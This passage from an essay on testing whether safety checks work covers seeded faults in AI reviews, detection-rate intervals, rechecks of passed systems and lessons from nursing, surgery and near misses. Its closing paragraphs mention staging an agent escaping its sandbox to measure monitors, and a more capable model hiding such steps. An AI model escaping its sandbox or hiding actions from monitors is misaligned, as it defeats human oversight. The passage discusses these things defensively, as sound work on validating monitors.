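Someone has to know how many errors a procedure catches. In the nursing simulation, researchers planted both wrong drugs and wrong doses, so they could tell that pairs were good at spotting the first and poor at spotting the second. A hospital that only counts completed double checks cannot learn this. Kroll and colleagues criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" in AI, among which they include auditing and documenting models. Measuring how many problems these practices detect is one way to find out whether they deserve the criticism.

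The people who run a procedure also need to learn about outcomes. Haynes and colleagues followed each patient until discharge or for 30 days. The Ontario government instead published the share of operations in which hospitals reported using a checklist, so a hospital could score 100% without knowing whether fewer patients were dying. Feedback probably also explains why outcome accountability worked better over ten months than in a single session.

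Checkers need enough independence to disagree. A second nurse who calculates the dose herself can catch a mistake that she would probably repeat if she had heard the first nurse's answer. Checkers also need freedom from pressure to approve. The Gujarat auditors gained this freedom when the plants no longer chose and paid them.

For a check to prevent harm, a bad result must be able to stop the work. Surgical teams confirm the patient's identity before the incision, when they can still cancel the operation. Confirming it afterwards would produce the same completed form but could not prevent the wrong operation. If a company announces a release date before a review, the reviewers may see little point in looking hard for faults that would delay the release.

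A procedure can be useful without meeting all these conditions. Asking surgeons and nurses to introduce themselves does not detect anything, but it may make a nurse more willing to speak up later. The conditions matter most for deciding how confident to be in a procedure, because without them people have little way of knowing whether it is useful.

### Planting faults in a review

The engineer's company could measure how well its review catches serious faults by planting some in the systems it reviews. A small team outside the review would prepare 50 systems, each with a serious fault modelled on one that had caused a real complaint, and submit them among the ordinary ones over several months. Reviewers would know about the test but not which systems were part of it. The team would keep a confidential list of these systems so that none could reach a customer.

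Suppose the reviewers find 30 of the 50 planted faults. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%, because they might have found a few more or fewer in another set of 50. If they really caught 95% of such faults, the chance of their finding 30 or fewer would be less than one in a trillion, so 50 planted faults are enough to reveal a seriously exaggerated detection rate.

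The company can then calculate how likely a system that passes review is to have a serious fault. As before, assume that 20% of systems have a serious fault before review and that 95% of sound systems pass.

| Detection rate | Faulty systems among those that pass | Warranted confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (low end) | 12.6% | 87.4% |
| 60% (estimate) | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 74% (high end) | 6.4% | 93.6% |

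Nobody could justify 99% confidence from this test. Planting more faults would narrow the interval, but slowly. If the company planted 200 and reviewers found 120, the interval would still run from about 53% to 67%.

The overall detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of fault. Suppose the 50 faults included ten each of five kinds, of which reviewers found ten, eight, six, four and two. If they found only two of the ten fairness faults, the estimated detection rate for fairness would be 20%, and a pass would multiply the odds that a system is fair by only about 1.2. Ten faults of each kind are too few for a precise estimate, but finding only two of ten would be a good reason to examine the fairness test next.

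Before learning the result, the reviewers and the engineers who rely on them should write down how many of the 50 faults they expect the review to catch. If their average estimate is 45 and the review catches 30, they have overestimated the detection rate by 30 percentage points. This measures their confidence in the procedure separately from their confidence in any one product.

People may accept a precaution without being misled about its flaws. Sandman describes informal focus groups in which his colleague Jody Lanard and a group of officials tested messages on hotel staff in Malaysia. Staff who heard that hand-washing was "not all that great against bird flu" but the best protection available planned to wash their hands more than staff who heard enthusiastic praise of it. Sandman admits that this is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that staff would ignore the review if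 a 60% detection rate appeared beside the label, as managers might fear.

### Rechecking systems that passed

Planted faults show how well reviewers find the kinds of faults the company thought to plant. To learn how many real faults they miss, the company has to recheck a random sample of the systems that passed. The people rechecking should examine outcomes directly, without seeing the first reviewers' notes, which could influence their judgment.

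Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the reviewers pass 840 of 1,000 systems and correctly stop 120 faulty ones. A recheck of 100 of the passed systems finds serious faults in ten, which suggests that about 84 of the 840 are faulty. The detection rate for real faults is then:

120 ÷ (120 + 84) = 59%

Because of chance in the sample, the review's true detection rate could be from about 45% to 74%. The recheckers will also miss some faults. If they catch only 80%, the ten they found would mean that about 105 of the passed systems are faulty, and the review's estimated detection rate would fall to 53%.

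The company can compare this figure with the catch rate for planted faults. If reviewers catch 90% of planted faults but only about 59% of real ones, the planted faults are too easy to find, and the company should make them harder before trusting the 90% figure.

The company can use the same sample for the calibration check described earlier if the reviewers and the engineer record a probability before each release. They could also briefly explain each estimate, so that the company can discuss their reasons with them as well as score their estimates. These two kinds of accountability worked well together in the forecasting tournament. The company should not use the scores to punish honest doubt, since that would give reviewers a reason to look for estimates that please their managers.

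As with a training run, the company should decide in advance what result would stop a release. For instance, if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted fairness faults, it could require a direct check of every new hiring tool's outcomes.

### Faults that nobody can plant

Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones for reasons that a company may not notice. The people who plant them share the reviewers' training and may think of the same faults. They also cannot plant a kind of fault that nobody has imagined. An artificial fault may also leave traces, such as an odd file name, that experienced reviewers learn to recognise.

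Planting faults can also change how carefully people look. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If a company's reviewers rarely see a real security fault, a test with many planted ones will overstate their normal performance. For example, if such a fault normally appears in ten of 1,000 systems, adding 50 planted cases would make it nearly six times as common. A permanent programme of planting faults might help, since reviewers who regularly see planted faults may stay alert for real ones.

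Rechecks have a different limit for catastrophes that have never happened, because the sample contains no failed cases. The company can stage steps that could lead to one, such as an agent trying to leave its sandbox, and measure how often monitors detect them. It still has to argue that a real catastrophe would involve similar steps and that a more capable model could not hide them.

Near misses provide some feedback where catastrophes do not. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan studied accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons and found that organisations often failed to learn from them because people wanted to avoid blame. Organisations could also read a near miss as proof that the safeguards had worked. If an AI company's monitor stops an escaping agent at the last moment, its staff could likewise become more confident after an event that should have worried them.
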